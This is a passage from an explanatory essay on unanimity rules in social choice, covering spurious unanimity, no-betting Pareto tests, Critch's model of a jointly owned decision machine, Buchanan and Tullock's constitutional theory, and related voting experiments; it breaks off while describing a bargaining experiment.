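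That objection has some force for the towns. An agent that starts at C and expects offers of B and then Q will rule out ending at Q, but it may pick either C or B. If it picks B, that arbitrary choice leaves Town 3 seven units worse off than under C. Nobody has weighed this loss against the other towns' gains or treated it as a reason against B. So memory prevents waste but doesn't give Town 3 the protection that a veto would.

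A group could get both by requiring unanimous approval of whole plans. The towns would then accept a plan to swap A for C and then C for A+, since all of them gain by the end. Town 3 could still block a plan that ended in B. But the towns would need to know in advance that A+ will be on offer, and Towns 1 and 2 would have to trust Town 3 not to stop at C.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

So far everyone has used the same probabilities. People who disagree about the facts can agree on an action for reasons that can't all be right. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying. Fighting is worthwhile for a man who thinks his chance of winning is above five in six (about 83%), and each puts his own at 85% or more. At exactly 85%, each expects a gain of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1.

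Both men therefore prefer the duel, and an agent that followed unanimous preference would rank it above peace. Yet one man will win and the other will die, so on any shared estimate of the odds their expected utilities add up to −4. They agree only because they hold opposite beliefs about who will win as well as opposite wishes. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

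Philippe Mongin named this problem spurious unanimity in a 1997 paper that remained unpublished for almost two decades. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he argued that an observer should respect a shared preference only if people also share their reasons for it. On his account, two people can each have a defensible reason for wanting the same thing, and the problem arises from combining their preferences. Mongin also distinguished preferences from decisions. A candidate who wins every vote is legitimately elected, even if some voters chose that candidate for tactical reasons and would have preferred somebody else. That seems right, and it means that spurious unanimity weakens the Pareto principle more than it weakens the idea that actual consent binds people.

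Gilboa and colleagues responded by narrowing the principle so that the agent has to respect unanimous indifference only between gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They proved that the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of people's probabilities. If the agent gives the duellists' beliefs equal weight, it thinks each man has an even chance of winning and expects a utility of −2 for each, so it ranks peace above the duel. But this brings back Harsanyi's weights and adds a second set for people's beliefs.

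Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people assign the same probability to an event only because each has different private information. Suppose two coins have landed, and Ann has seen only one and Bob only the other. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the coins match, but together they have enough information to know for certain. An agent that deferred to their shared estimate would ignore that information.

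Another approach, proposed by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), avoids weights. It counts a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and they would all still prefer it under some single set of probabilities, which nobody has to actually hold. Suppose Ann thinks the price of oil will probably exceed $100 and Bill thinks it probably won't, so they each bet a dollar. The bet fails the test because they have two dollars between them whatever happens, so no shared probabilities could lead both to expect more than one dollar.

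The same test allows people to share risks. In another of the paper's examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of earning $10 million but won't risk $1 million of her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he invests the $1 million for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still accept the deal if Barry shared Agnes's optimism, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

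The towns' gamble between B and C also passes, even if Town 1 is 90% sure of B and Town 3 is 90% sure of C, because each town would still prefer the gamble to A if they all thought B and C were equally likely. An agent can therefore screen out bets without weighing one town against another, though it has to approve fewer changes. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

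Such people create a further problem, which *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* set out in December 2025. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. Depending on world events, one of them will gain 30 units of utility and the other will lose 70, while the status quo gives both zero. Both think the chance that events will favour Ann could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80% Ann expects to gain 10, and at 20% Bob does, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform on every plausible estimate.

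The reform leaves Ann and Bob 40 units worse off in total whatever happens, so an agent that weighted them equally would reject it whatever probabilities it used. Respecting their shared hesitation would instead mean refusing to rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. The paper proves that, when people's tastes are sufficiently varied, an agent that always respects such shared hesitation can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people all hold the same single, precise probability estimate. Otherwise, the agent must follow one person's tastes alone. Sharing a range of estimates isn't enough, because Ann and Bob can each rely on a different part of it. The paper proposes respecting shared hesitation only where people's tastes don't conflict, which excludes the cases where a group most needs help.

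### Rewarding the better forecaster

Respecting people's unanimous preferences has a surprising consequence if they insist on acting on their own beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch studied two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them, knowing that they disagree about the world. Critch asked which policies are Pareto-optimal, where a policy specifies what the machine will do after each possible observation and each party judges it by their own beliefs.

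In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

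A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights after looking at the cake can't carry out this policy. With equal weights it would always split the cake, since 20 each beats a whole cake for one. Critch proved that, after an observation o, a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o]

where w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities they gave to what the machine has observed, and the E terms are the utilities that each now expects. The formula follows from maximising a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities in advance, which splits into a separate problem for each observation. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's. After two independent observations of this kind, they would count 81 times as much. When the parties share the same beliefs,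 the weights never move and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

Critch describes such a machine as settling bets between its owners, and the cake agreement is spurious by the no-betting test. Whatever the true chance of red, the all-or-nothing policy produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. But Critch wanted to find terms that rival companies or states would accept instead of building competing machines, and for that purpose their actual beliefs matter, even if some are wrong. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's views and still disagree, so they have already had the chance to learn from each other.

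Pareto optimality alone does not determine the parties' starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy that serves only the first party can be Pareto optimal. The parties would also have reasons to misreport their beliefs. And if a party's forecasts turn out badly, its interests lose influence along with its opinions. Bob accepted the policy when he thought there was a one-in-ten chance of red. Once the robot sees red and gives Alice the whole cake, he has the same motive to back out as Town 3 would have after losing a lottery.

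## Why did Buchanan and Tullock want unanimity on rules but not on every decision?

Alice and Bob accepted their robot's policy even though it would leave one of them with no cake. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argued that citizens could agree on the rules of politics in a similar way, knowing that some later decisions would go against them. Their theory grew out of a proposal about taxation that Knut Wicksell published in 1896.

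### Wicksell's proposal

Parliaments usually decide how to raise money separately from how to spend it. Wicksell wanted them to vote on each spending project together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to approve the package only if everyone or nearly everyone accepted it. He wanted taxation to be as fair as an ordinary purchase, in which nobody pays more than they think the item is worth (Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell*).

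Suppose three taxpayers are considering a bridge that costs 90 and is worth 80 to the first and 20 to each of the others. If each has to pay 30, the second and third will vote against it, even though it is worth 120 in all. If they pay 60, 15 and 15 instead, all three gain. Now suppose a harbour also costs 90 and is worth 40, 35 and 5 to them. With equal taxes it passes by two votes to one. But it is worth only 80 in all, so at least one taxpayer must lose however they divide the cost.

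Wicksell held that, at least in theory, a worthwhile project always has some division of costs that everyone would accept. If a parliament could find none, he took that as the "sole possible" proof that the project wasn't worth the sacrifice. The bridge passes this test and the harbour fails it, without anyone adding up what either is worth to different people. But the test is reliable only if people bargain honestly. The second taxpayer might reject the bridge at a price of 15 in the hope of paying 5.

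Wicksell was a social reformer who wanted a larger public sector and thought his rule would help create one. According to Thomas, Wicksell expected much of the opposition to useful state institutions to disappear once people knew they would never have to pay more than they or their representatives had accepted. This could happen with the bridge, which loses a majority vote under equal taxes but wins everyone's support under different ones.

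*Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)* reports that Wicksell relaxed his unanimity requirement to approval by about three quarters or seven eighths of a parliament elected by proportional representation. In a chamber of 100, a three-quarters rule lets 75 members overrule 25, and a seven-eighths rule lets 88 overrule 12. Wicksell also worried about a handful of members obstructing everyone else. The relaxed rule prevents this, but some people might have to pay for things they would have refused.

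Buchanan paid tribute to Wicksell's influence on his ideas in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (1986). *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) traces both Buchanan's approach to public finance and Richard Musgrave's very different one to the same essay by Wicksell.

### Each person as the judge of their own interest

Buchanan and Tullock rejected the idea of a "public interest" separate from the interests of individual people. They assumed that people want different things and would still do so however well informed they were, but not that people are selfish. Essential Scholars (2023), in an introduction to Buchanan's work, links his insistence on consent to the view that value is subjective, so nobody can know another person's mind. He and Tullock therefore accepted only unanimous consent as proof that a change is an improvement.

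Unanimity also solved a logical problem for Buchanan and Tullock. If a majority chooses the voting rule, somebody must first have decided that a majority may choose it, and that decision needed a rule too, and so on. Unanimity ends this regress because if everybody wants something that is within their power, they will do it whatever the rule is. Buchanan and Tullock therefore assumed unanimity at the constitutional stage, without describing how people would reach it. They then asked which rules a person would accept at that stage for all later decisions.

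### External costs and decision costs

Buchanan and Tullock's answer depends on two kinds of cost. One is external costs, the losses a person expects from decisions that others take without that person's agreement. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter on Econlib, they start with an extreme rule that lets any one member act for the whole group. Their example is street repairs that any resident can order and all residents pay for. Suppose nine householders share the bills equally. A householder who orders a repair costing 90 pays only 10, so will order it even if it is worth just 20 to them. The other eight will do the same, and everybody ends up paying for repairs that aren't worth the money.

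Fewer of these repairs will happen if two householders have to agree, and fewer still if three do. External costs therefore fall as the required number rises, and they reach zero at unanimity because nobody will knowingly approve a decision that leaves them worse off. But external costs include only harm from what the group does, and a person may also suffer because the group fails to act. Robert Tollison recalls in a foreword to *The Calculus of Consent* that some early reviewers thought the emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo.

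Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. When a proposal needs only a few supporters out of many, anyone who asks for too much is easy to replace. As the rule approaches unanimity, there are fewer possible replacements. Under unanimity, each member has a monopoly over their own consent, which the others can't do without.

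The three-town example shows what this monopoly is worth. Project B gives Towns 1 and 2 a combined gain of 18 units and costs Town 3 one unit. If two towns are enough to pass it, they don't need Town 3's vote. Under a unanimity rule, Town 3 can demand 17 units for its vote, and Towns 1 and 2 would still be better off than with no project because they would keep one unit between them. After covering its loss of one unit, Town 3 would have 16 of the 17 units that B creates as a reward for holding out.

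Town 1 and Town 2 can make the same threat. Each gains by pretending to care less about B than it does and by seeming ready to walk away. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also on Econlib, describes such bargaining as a struggle over a pie of fixed size, so the effort is a pure loss to the group. If the talks cost the towns 18 units in lawyers and delays, they would have been better off not starting.

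Buchanan and Tullock were not entirely consistent about how such talks end. In one chapter they say that agreement in a large group would normally be almost impossible, and that the costs might approach infinity if they include the value of bargains that people never make. In another they say that rational bargainers, however many there are, will eventually reach a deal that leaves no further mutual gains. Requiring unanimity would lose the group the whole project in the first case, but only time and effort in the second.

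People can hold out for more only if no one else's consent can replace theirs, so requiring slightly less than unanimity can make agreement much easier. Buchanan and Tullock point out that it is harder to get the agreement of all 51 members of one group than of any 51 members of a group of 100. Some American towns applied the same idea to zoning, letting a landowner get an exemption from the rules unless owners of 20% of the nearby property objected. If ten neighbours owned equal shares of that property, one of them could not block an exemption without an ally, and so had good reason to accept reasonable compensation.

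### The cheapest rule

A person choosing a rule wants to minimize the sum of the two costs. Suppose k members of a committee of nine must agree before it acts, and each member expects an external cost of (9 − k)² and a decision cost of 0.5k². These formulas are illustrative, but they have the shapes that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

| Members who must agree (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
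|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.5 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| 5 | 16 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 7 | 4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| 9 | 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The best rule requires six of the nine members to agree. Moving from five to six cuts external cost by 7 units and adds 5.5 units of decision cost, while moving from six to seven cuts external cost by only 5 and adds 6.5. Unanimity has a total cost of 40.5, the same as letting any three members decide for everyone.

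Without decision costs, only external costs would remain, and unanimity would be the best rule. With these formulas, unanimity has the lowest total cost once decision costs fall below about 12% of the figures in the table. The Econlib chapter on unanimity therefore treats it as the ideal and every other rule as a compromise to reduce decision costs. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people might sensibly accept worse decisions under majority rule in order to spend less time arguing.

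The voting rule also affects whether people want the group to handle a matter at all. Suppose that leaving it to private action would do each member 30 units of harm, perhaps through smoke from a neighbour's chimney. Collective action is then worthwhile if the rule requires five, six or seven members to agree. If it requires four, members have too much to fear from the committee's decisions, and if it requires eight, they will spend too much effort on reaching agreement. The expected harm and effort total 33 units under either of those rules, so members would prefer to leave the matter to private action.

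Different activities call for different rules. If the committee could take away a member's house, external costs might be ten times as high. Unanimity would then be the rule with the lowest cost, at 40.5, compared with 42 for eight out of nine. If the committee only chose the colour of the curtains, external costs might be a fifth as high, and the agreement of any three members would be enough. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a rational person would want several decision rules, which is what they took having a constitution to mean.

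Group size also matters. A simple majority takes 51 people in a town of 100 and 501 in a town of 1,000, so the smaller town can more easily require a larger share. Buchanan and Tullock therefore favoured giving each task to the smallest unit of government that contains most of its effects. They added that if people can easily move to another town, a local majority can't make them lose more than they would lose by moving.

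All of this depends on the shapes of the curves, which Buchanan and Tullock derived from reasoning and everyday experience of committees. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, draws versions of the model with concave curves and with several equally good rules. If both curves are concave, so is their sum, and its lowest point must lie at one end. The best rule would then be either to let any one member act or to require everybody's agreement. Only evidence about how real groups behave can show which shape is right.

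### Why simple majority is not special

Nothing in the table singles out five of nine, the smallest majority. Unanimity has a special place in the theory because external costs disappear there, but Buchanan and Tullock saw no sharp difference among the other rules. As they put it, 51% of the voters did not seem much better than 49%. Simple majority would be special only if one of the cost curves bent sharply at the halfway point, and they thought anyone who claimed that it did should have to prove it.

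One reason to expect such a bend is that when fewer than half the members can act for the group, two separate sets of members can make contradictory decisions. Four of the nine could order a wall and another four could order its removal. If five must agree, any two winning groups share at least one member, who would have to support both orders. Majority rule therefore has an advantage over every smaller requirement, but requiring six or seven out of nine has the same advantage.

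### Choosing rules before knowing who will win

Whether the three towns should accept majority voting for a long series of projects depends on how much they could gain or lose. Suppose that in nine proposals out of ten, two towns gain 10 and 8 and the third loses 1, as in B. In the tenth, the third town loses 100. Each town thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the three positions.

A town that doesn't know its position can expect to gain 17 ÷ 3, or about 5.7 units, from a proposal of the common kind and to lose 82 ÷ 3, or about 27.3 units, from one of the damaging kind. Majority voting passes both kinds, so each town can expect an average gain of about 2.4 units per proposal. Under unanimity, the towns would pass the first kind with compensation and reject the second, for an average gain of 5.1 units before bargaining costs. If each town expects bargaining to cost it more than the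 difference, about 2.7 units per proposal, all three will prefer majority voting, although each knows that it will sometimes lose.

Buchanan and Tullock stress that nobody here has to compare one person's gains with another's. A town compares its own gains from winning votes with its own losses from losing them. It is debatable whether this avoids aggregation or only moves it inside each person's calculation, but they see the agreement on majority voting as just as genuine as an agreement on a single project. They compare it to players settling the rules of a game before they play. No player knows which rule will help them in a particular round, so they can all look for rules that make a good game.

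People will still disagree about rules, since they may expect the same rule to work differently. Buchanan and Tullock thought discussion could settle these disagreements more easily than conflicts of interest. They also argued that anyone seeking a rule that favours their own side would have to predict which issues will arise and how the votes will go, gain more on those issues than they lose on all the others from having a worse rule, and get everyone else to accept the biased rule. The unanimity requirement alone creates that last condition, which would stop a biased rule even if people knew exactly which side they would be on. But they might then fail to agree on any rule.

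The argument fails if positions are fixed. If Town 3 lies downstream and will lose from every project, it has no reason to accept majority voting, however large the average gain. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, where one group can count on staying in power. They thought it could apply to a society with many groups as long as people move between them and alliances keep changing.

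### Vote trading

Majority voting gives a person who barely cares about a proposal as much weight as one whose livelihood depends on it. Trading votes can correct this. A minority that feels strongly about one issue can offer its support on others, and both sides may benefit. *Simple Majority Voting*, another Econlib chapter, makes this case for vote trading and then shows how it can go wrong.

The chapter describes a township of 100 farmers, where each local road serves only four or five of them and all 100 share the cost of every repair. If the farmers vote on each road separately and never trade votes, no road gets repaired, because nearly everyone would be paying for a road they don't use. To illustrate the effect of trading votes, suppose 20 roads serve five farmers each. A repair costs each of the 100 farmers 1 unit and is worth 15 to each of the five who use the road. The total cost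 is 100 and the total value is 75, so the repair isn't worth doing.

The farmers on 11 roads, 55 people in all, can nevertheless agree to vote for one another's repairs. Each of them pays 11 for a benefit of 15 and gains 4, while each of the other 45 farmers loses 11. Those 45 can then make their own bargains with some of the original 55. If the farmers on every road find partners on ten others, all 20 repairs will pass, and every farmer will pay 20 for a benefit of 15. A farmer who refused to trade would do even worse, because they would pay for other people's roads and get no repair.

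Buchanan and Tullock thought changing the rule would work better than appealing to the farmers' consciences. Even if farmers voted for each repair by the standard they thought right for the whole township, anyone who voted only for their own road would gain at the others' expense, so Buchanan and Tullock expected the practice to break down. Under Wicksell's three-quarters requirement, a coalition would need 75 farmers from 15 roads. Each member would pay 15 for a repair worth 15, and so would gain nothing. If each repair were worth 25 to each user, all 100 farmers could gain by repairing every road, even under a unanimity rule.

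### Limits on what majorities may decide

Majorities can do harm even when nobody intends it, because a winning coalition can ignore the losses it imposes on everybody else. Buchanan and Tullock saw the fear that people will use politics to exploit one another as the reason to have constitutional limits at all. They argued that the more a decision could harm someone, the larger the share of people who should have to agree to it. They applied this above all to changes in people's established rights, including rights to property. They thought a person might refuse any rule for such changes that fell much short of unanimity, and might prefer to put up with the harm that private action causes.

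In 1962, Buchanan and Tullock observed that Western countries had removed many constitutional barriers to economic intervention over the previous three decades. Legislatures could now impose severe losses on some people and give large gains to others. Someone who did not know which group they would be in might therefore want new restraints on legislatures.

Under the theory, those restraints can take forms other than a high voting threshold. Laws that apply to everyone alike and charges that make users pay for a service both make it harder for a coalition to shift costs onto outsiders. With these safeguards, people can safely accept a smaller majority. For example, if only the five farmers on each road paid for its repair, each would owe 20 for a benefit of 15, so they would have no reason to trade votes to get it repaired.

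The case for protecting property in particular depends on how large people expect the costs to be, which Buchanan and Tullock did not measure. Someone who expects to own little and live beside a polluting factory may fear unregulated private action more than a hostile legislature. By Buchanan and Tullock's method, that person could reasonably want a simple majority to have the power to regulate the factory. An owner who expects to lose from regulation could just as reasonably want a veto. If they were uncertain enough about their future positions, both would weigh both risks, but they would still need to estimate how likely and how serious each one is.

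Buchanan and Tullock expected people in divided societies to want rules close to unanimity, because they would fear one another's decisions. But they also expected agreement under such rules to be especially hard to reach there, and they saw no voting rule that would solve this problem. They advised deciding fewer things collectively, and suggested that many activities which Sweden could sensibly leave to government should remain private in India, Switzerland or the United States.

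## Does agreement on rules avoid weighing people against each other?

Buchanan and Tullock said that a person choosing a voting rule never has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, describe this chooser as someone who expects to be equally likely to hold any position in society and wants the highest expected utility. The economist William Vickrey in 1945 and Harsanyi in 1953 had already imagined an observer in almost the same position, and used it to argue for adding up everybody's interests.

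### An equal chance of being anyone

Suppose the observer must choose among the three towns' projects without knowing which town they will live in. B's average gain is about 5.7, against about 2.7 for both A and C, so the observer chooses B, the project that Town 3 would veto. Because the number of towns is fixed, the project with the highest average gain always has the highest total gain too.

A more cautious observer still adds up people's gains and losses. If losing a unit hurts five times as much as gaining one helps, B scores (10 + 8 − 5) ÷ 3, or about 4.3, and the observer still prefers it.

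Economists call this argument the impartial observer theorem. It differs from Harsanyi's other theorem, on weighted sums, because it starts from one person's choice under uncertainty rather than from preferences that everyone shares. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, found that it depends on two doubtful assumptions: that the observer has an equal chance of being each person, and that all observers have the same "extended preferences", which rank being a particular person in a particular situation. If a project floods Town 3's burial ground, a religious observer may think being a resident of Town 3 would be much worse than a secular observer would. The two observers will then use different numbers to add up the towns' interests, and the theorem doesn't determine whose numbers to use.

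Buchanan and Tullock's chooser has an easier task, because they keep their own tastes and consider only positions they might hold themselves. The chooser doesn't need to know how a loss feels to anyone else, so people can agree on a rule without comparing their interests. But if they agree on majority voting, they accept a procedure that lets gains to some people prevail over losses to others.

Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, but he denied that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they would have no basis for any probabilities, and that they would be choosing once, for their whole lives, with some outcomes they could not accept. They would therefore try to make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls meant this rule for a society's basic institutions. Applied to the towns, it would reject B, like the rule Nagel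 once considered, by comparing the towns' positions without adding them up. Harsanyi objected that the rule makes the choice depend entirely on the worst outcome, however unlikely.

### The chance of being on the losing side

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the political scientist Douglas Rae looked for the best voting rule without using costs or utilities. He asked how often a committee member could expect to lose, either because a proposal they wanted failed or because one they opposed passed. He assumed that members vote independently and that every issue matters equally to them.

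If each of five members is equally likely to vote yes or no, there are 32 equally likely combinations of votes. The table shows the number in which one particular member loses.

| Votes needed | Wanted proposal fails | Unwanted proposal passes | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 47% |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 31% |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 47% |

Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority minimises a member's chance of losing in a committee of any size. Unanimity never imposes an unwanted change, but it blocks so many wanted ones that a member loses as often as under a rule that lets anybody act alone.

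If exactly three of the five people want a proposal, passing it disappoints two and rejecting it disappoints three. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the five will therefore want it to pass. They care only about their own chance of losing, but they have to count the people on each side to work it out.

The result can change if an unwanted change hurts more than a missed opportunity, which is how Rae expected conservatives to see it. Suppose a missed opportunity counts as a loss of 1 and an unwanted change as a loss of w. Over the 32 combinations, the total loss is 5 + 5w when three votes are needed, 11 + w when four are needed, and 15 under unanimity. Majority voting is best until w reaches 1.5. Requiring four votes is best when w is between 1.5 and 4, and requiring all five is best when w is above 4.

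An official adding up gains and losses would set the same thresholds. Gains and losses cancel when three people each gain 1 and two each lose 1.5, or when four people each gain 1 and one loses 4. Someone who adds up interests can therefore choose a stricter voting rule because they expect larger losses. In this model, unanimity is the best rule only when one person's loss is more than the other four people's gains combined.

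The equal odds also depend on members voting independently. Rae noticed that three of the five members could do better by first taking a majority vote among themselves and then all voting for the winning side. Each would get their way 12 times in 16 instead of 11. The other two members could no longer affect the result, so each would get their way only 8 times in 16.

People may be able to agree on a voting rule even when they know which group they belong to. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) simulates a town of 100 voters, in which 35 tend to lose from a proposal, 35 tend to gain and 30 are in between. Low thresholds for passing a proposal hurt the first group most, but everyone's expected losses fall almost to zero once a proposal needs more than about 60 votes, so all three groups could accept a threshold in that range. But only about 50 people in this town would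 favour a typical proposal, so such a threshold protects people mainly by blocking nearly every proposal.

A stricter threshold can even increase losses. In another version of the simulation, the town considers a series of proposals, each of which helps some groups but harms others more. If the threshold is low, the town passes an early, mild proposal and stops there, but a somewhat higher threshold leads it to reject that proposal and pass a harsher one later.

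### Projects that unanimity would block

In *Unanimity and majority rule*, Guttman (1998) challenged Buchanan and Tullock's view that unanimity would be the ideal rule if bargaining took no time or effort. As Miller and Vanberg summarise the objection, unanimity can stop a project that would greatly benefit a majority and slightly harm a minority. An uncertain chooser, who might turn out to be anyone, would want every such project to go ahead if they didn't mind risk. Dougherty and colleagues note that Guttman judged voting rules by the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers.

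Miller and Vanberg accept what Guttman says about the chooser but reply that he overlooks compensation, which could in principle win unanimous support for any project whose benefits exceed its costs.

This answers Guttman when money can make up for the loss and bargaining costs little. But *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) argues that when people can pay each other and bargaining is costly, a unanimity rule can defeat a measure that every member favours in principle. Suppose a project would give each of the three towns 2 units. All of them want it, but if each demands a payment for its vote and the talks would cost 7 units, more than the 6 they would gain together, they are better off dropping it.

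*The Disunity of Unanimity* also points out that when payments are possible and bargaining costs nothing, the voting rule doesn't affect whether a measure passes. Suppose B would cost Town 3 a hundred units instead of one. Town 3 would veto it under unanimity. Under majority voting, Town 3 could pay Town 2 twenty units to vote no, which is more than Town 2 could get from B even if Town 1 gave it Town 1's entire gain. B fails either way, but under majority voting Town 3 has to pay to avoid being harmed.

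Guttman's chooser is indifferent to risk and equally likely to be any town, so they expect the same average whether or not the losers receive compensation, and will prefer to skip the payments if arranging them costs anything. The case for actually paying Town 3 has to come from aversion to risk, or from the view that Town 3 is entitled not to be harmed without its consent.

### Whose agreement?

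So far the agreement has been hypothetical, among people who don't know what positions they will hold. Buchanan (1975) later gave up much of this uncertainty in *The Limits of Liberty*, which begins with people who know they differ in strength and talent. In anarchy they divide their effort between producing things, stealing and guarding what they have. All of them can gain by recognising one another's property and paying someone to enforce it. Suppose a strong person ends up with 8 units in anarchy and a weak one with 2, and peace would give them 16 to share. Both might accept a split of 9 and 7, or one of 13 and 3. But the strong person will refuse anything below 8, even if most of that 8 came from theft.

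Pierre Lemieux, writing on Econlib, concludes that people who are better at predation than production may have to be paid before they consent. This could justify a welfare state, if helping the poor costs taxpayers less than the theft and violence it prevents.

This bargain avoids aggregation because nobody in it averages over positions, but its terms depend on what each person could get by force. If people were uncertain about their positions, they wouldn't know who was strong and the terms would be more impartial, but they would again be calculating average gains. So neither of Buchanan's two books gives an agreement that is both impartial and free of weighing.

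Buchanan wrote, "We start from here, from where we are," and asked whether existing institutions could conceptually have emerged from such a contract. He did not claim that anyone had signed one. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of the same book, he acknowledged that his basic analysis applied only to a community whose members live forever. People in real communities inherit terms they never negotiated.

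The political theorist Anthony de Jasay thought the contract had a deeper problem. If people can keep agreements without a state to enforce them, they don't need to create one. If they can't, they have no way to enforce the agreement that creates it.

The philosopher Hartmut Kliemt, in Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism*, distinguishes two kinds of unanimity. Under individual unanimity, people who agree on something may go ahead with it. Under collective unanimity, they must first get the whole group's authorisation. If Towns 1 and 2 want to build a footpath between them at their own expense, they can start work under individual unanimity, but Town 3 can stop them under collective unanimity.

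Kliemt argues that *The Calculus of Consent* assumes collective unanimity, at least implicitly. Everybody can have a veto over harm only if all actions are forbidden until everybody allows them, so the group must already have authority over whatever its members want to do. De Jasay started from the opposite default, that every act is permitted, and left people to deal with harmful side effects through conventions and private agreements. Under that default, Towns 1 and 2 could agree to build a factory whose smoke drifts over Town 3. Someone has to choose a default before unanimity can operate, and people who expect to build factories and people who expect to live beside them will disagree about which to choose.

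### A veto over moral rules

The philosopher Gerald Gaus also gave everyone a veto but started from liberty. *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) is about the moral rules that people enforce on each other through blame, such as rules about promises and property. Gaus held that a rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason, by their own values, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter, a requirement he called public justification. If one person has sufficient reason to prefer no rule, the rule lacks that authority, however much good it would do others.

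Suppose A, B and C are rival rules for using a shared river, with the same gains for the three towns as before, and Q means having no rule. Town 3 has a defeating reason against B, but A and C survive because every town prefers either of them to having no rule. Gaus did not choose between them by adding up their benefits. He thought a society might settle on one through habit and imitation, because once most people follow A, the rest would rather join them than have no shared rule. Town 3 would then get 1 instead of the 6 it would get under C. Nobody would have weighed that difference against what Towns 1 and 2 gain from A, and A might have prevailed only because those towns adopted it first.

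The veto also helps people who do well when there is no rule. If a factory owner upstream has a sincere and intelligible reason to prefer unrestricted use of the river, no rule against pollution has authority over anyone. Scanlon's contractualism would instead require comparing the owner's objection with those of people downstream.

Nobody casts these vetoes in practice. Gaus counted the reasons that people would recognise after a respectable amount of reasoning, so a philosopher has to work out what those reasons are. The factory owner could defeat a rule because of a false belief about pollution if the philosopher corrects too few of people's mistakes, but correcting too many may produce reasons that the owner would no longer recognise.

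### Would rational people agree?

Theories of hypothetical agreement usually assume that people who reason well will accept the same rules. *Rationality, uncertainty, and unanimity* (2020) challenges this assumption with a formal model. Like contract theorists generally, the paper assumes that agents maximise expected utility, must agree unanimously and are uncertain about how societies work. It adds the assumption that they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. It concludes that theories close to this model fail to justify their conclusions, and that anyone defending a different kind of contract theory must explain which assumption they reject.

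The example of the towns shows how such a disagreement could arise. Suppose, as before, that majority voting passes proposals like B and also some that would leave the third town a hundred units worse off. If each town is equally likely to be in any position, majority voting is better than having no common projects as long as fewer than about 17% of proposals are damaging in this way. Ann and Bob both think the true share is either 10% or 25%. Ann initially gives the higher figure a one-in-ten chance, and Bob gives it nine in ten.

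They then study a record of past votes that is three times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one. By Bayes' rule, Ann's belief in the higher figure rises to 25% and Bob's to 96%. Ann now expects about 14% of proposals to be damaging and accepts majority voting. Bob expects about 24% and rejects it. They disagree even though they want the same things, have seen the same evidence and have reasoned correctly. More evidence would eventually bring their beliefs together, but much of it would have to come from years of majority voting, which Bob has good reason to refuse.

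## What happens when groups decide by unanimity in experiments?

Economists can get some evidence about voting rules by paying volunteers to bargain in a laboratory. Most of these experiments compare unanimity with simple majority. They test Buchanan and Tullock's prediction that agreement takes more time and effort when everyone has a veto, and some also test whether vetoes lead to better results.

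### Dividing a shrinking sum

Miller and Vanberg recruited 48 Oxford students and put them in groups of three, each with £20 to divide. Half the students decided by majority and half by unanimity. In each round all three members proposed a division, everybody voted on every proposal, and a computer picked one proposal at random. If it had enough votes, the group divided the money that way. If not, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. The students played 15 times, with new partners each time.

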